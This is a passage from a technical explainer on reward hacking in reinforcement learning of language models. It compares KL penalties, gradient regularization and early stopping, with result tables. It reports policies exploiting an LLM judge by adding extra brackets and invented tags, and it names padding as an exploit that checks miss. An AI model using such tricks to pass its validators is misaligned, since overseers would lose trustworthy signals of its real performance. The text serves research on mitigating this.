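Developers who can't improve the validator can limit how hard the policy optimizes against it. Increasing $\beta$, the penalty for leaving the reference policy, reduces exploitation and learning together. Suppose the reference policy gives correct answers 8% of the time, wrong answers that the validator accepts 2% of the time, and rejected answers otherwise. The exact solution of the usual objective then gives:

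| Penalty | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 8% | 2% | 90% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 19% | 5% | 77% |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 69% | 17% | 14% |

The stronger penalty prevents most of the accepted errors but also most of the improvement, and a fifth of accepted answers are wrong regardless of $\beta$. As Moya and colleagues note, the penalty limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction. The penalty keeps accepted errors rare only if they are rare in the reference policy and the trained policy stays close to it.

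When real training would reduce the share of accepted errors, the penalty may preserve those errors. This may explain why a penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% in one of Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the validator, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found. They trained two small models on school mathematics, using either a rule-based check or a language model with 1.5 billion parameters as the judge. The judge saw the correct answer. The table gives accuracy on test problems:

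| Training | Rules, 0.5B model | Rules, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Penalty for leaving the reference policy | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule-based check, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made little difference to the larger one. With the judge, the penalty kept the larger model from collapsing. Without it, the policies learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented tags. Even with the penalty, training with the judge gave much worse results than training with the rules.

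Gradient regularization, the last row, penalizes steep slopes in the reward instead of distance from the reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits are often narrow peaks, where a small change in the policy would lose much of the reward. Their method adds little to training time, because generating answers takes far longer than updating the model. But their proof assumes continuous actions, whereas text is discrete, and they acknowledge that the method could favour a broad exploit. Padding may be a broad exploit, since a policy can add superfluous content in many ways that a check won't detect.

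### Stopping early

Early stopping also limits how far the policy moves, and it saves computation. In the medical run with the weaker judge, stopping at step 200 would have kept the best HealthBench score. It would not have reached the higher score that the run with the stronger judge achieved later, because early stopping can only select from the policies that a run already produces.

A held-out panel can show when to stop training, which the training score can't, but the panel has to run throughout. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that takes less computation and needs only the policy and the rubrics. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers measure how much less probable the same answers are under the policy without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. With the weaker judge, the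 difference stopped shrinking partway through training.

In all four main runs, this signal reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. This is only a rough guide, because the useful part of a run may last only 200 steps. The signal measures only how well the policy has learned the rubrics, so it can't show what they leave out.

Stopping early works best when the policy first improves and later learns an exploit. If training makes the policy worse from the start, as in Moya and colleagues' simulation where half of the accepted answers were wrong, the untrained policy is best. If the validator mostly rejects correct answers, learning may simply be slow, and stopping early would prevent further improvement.
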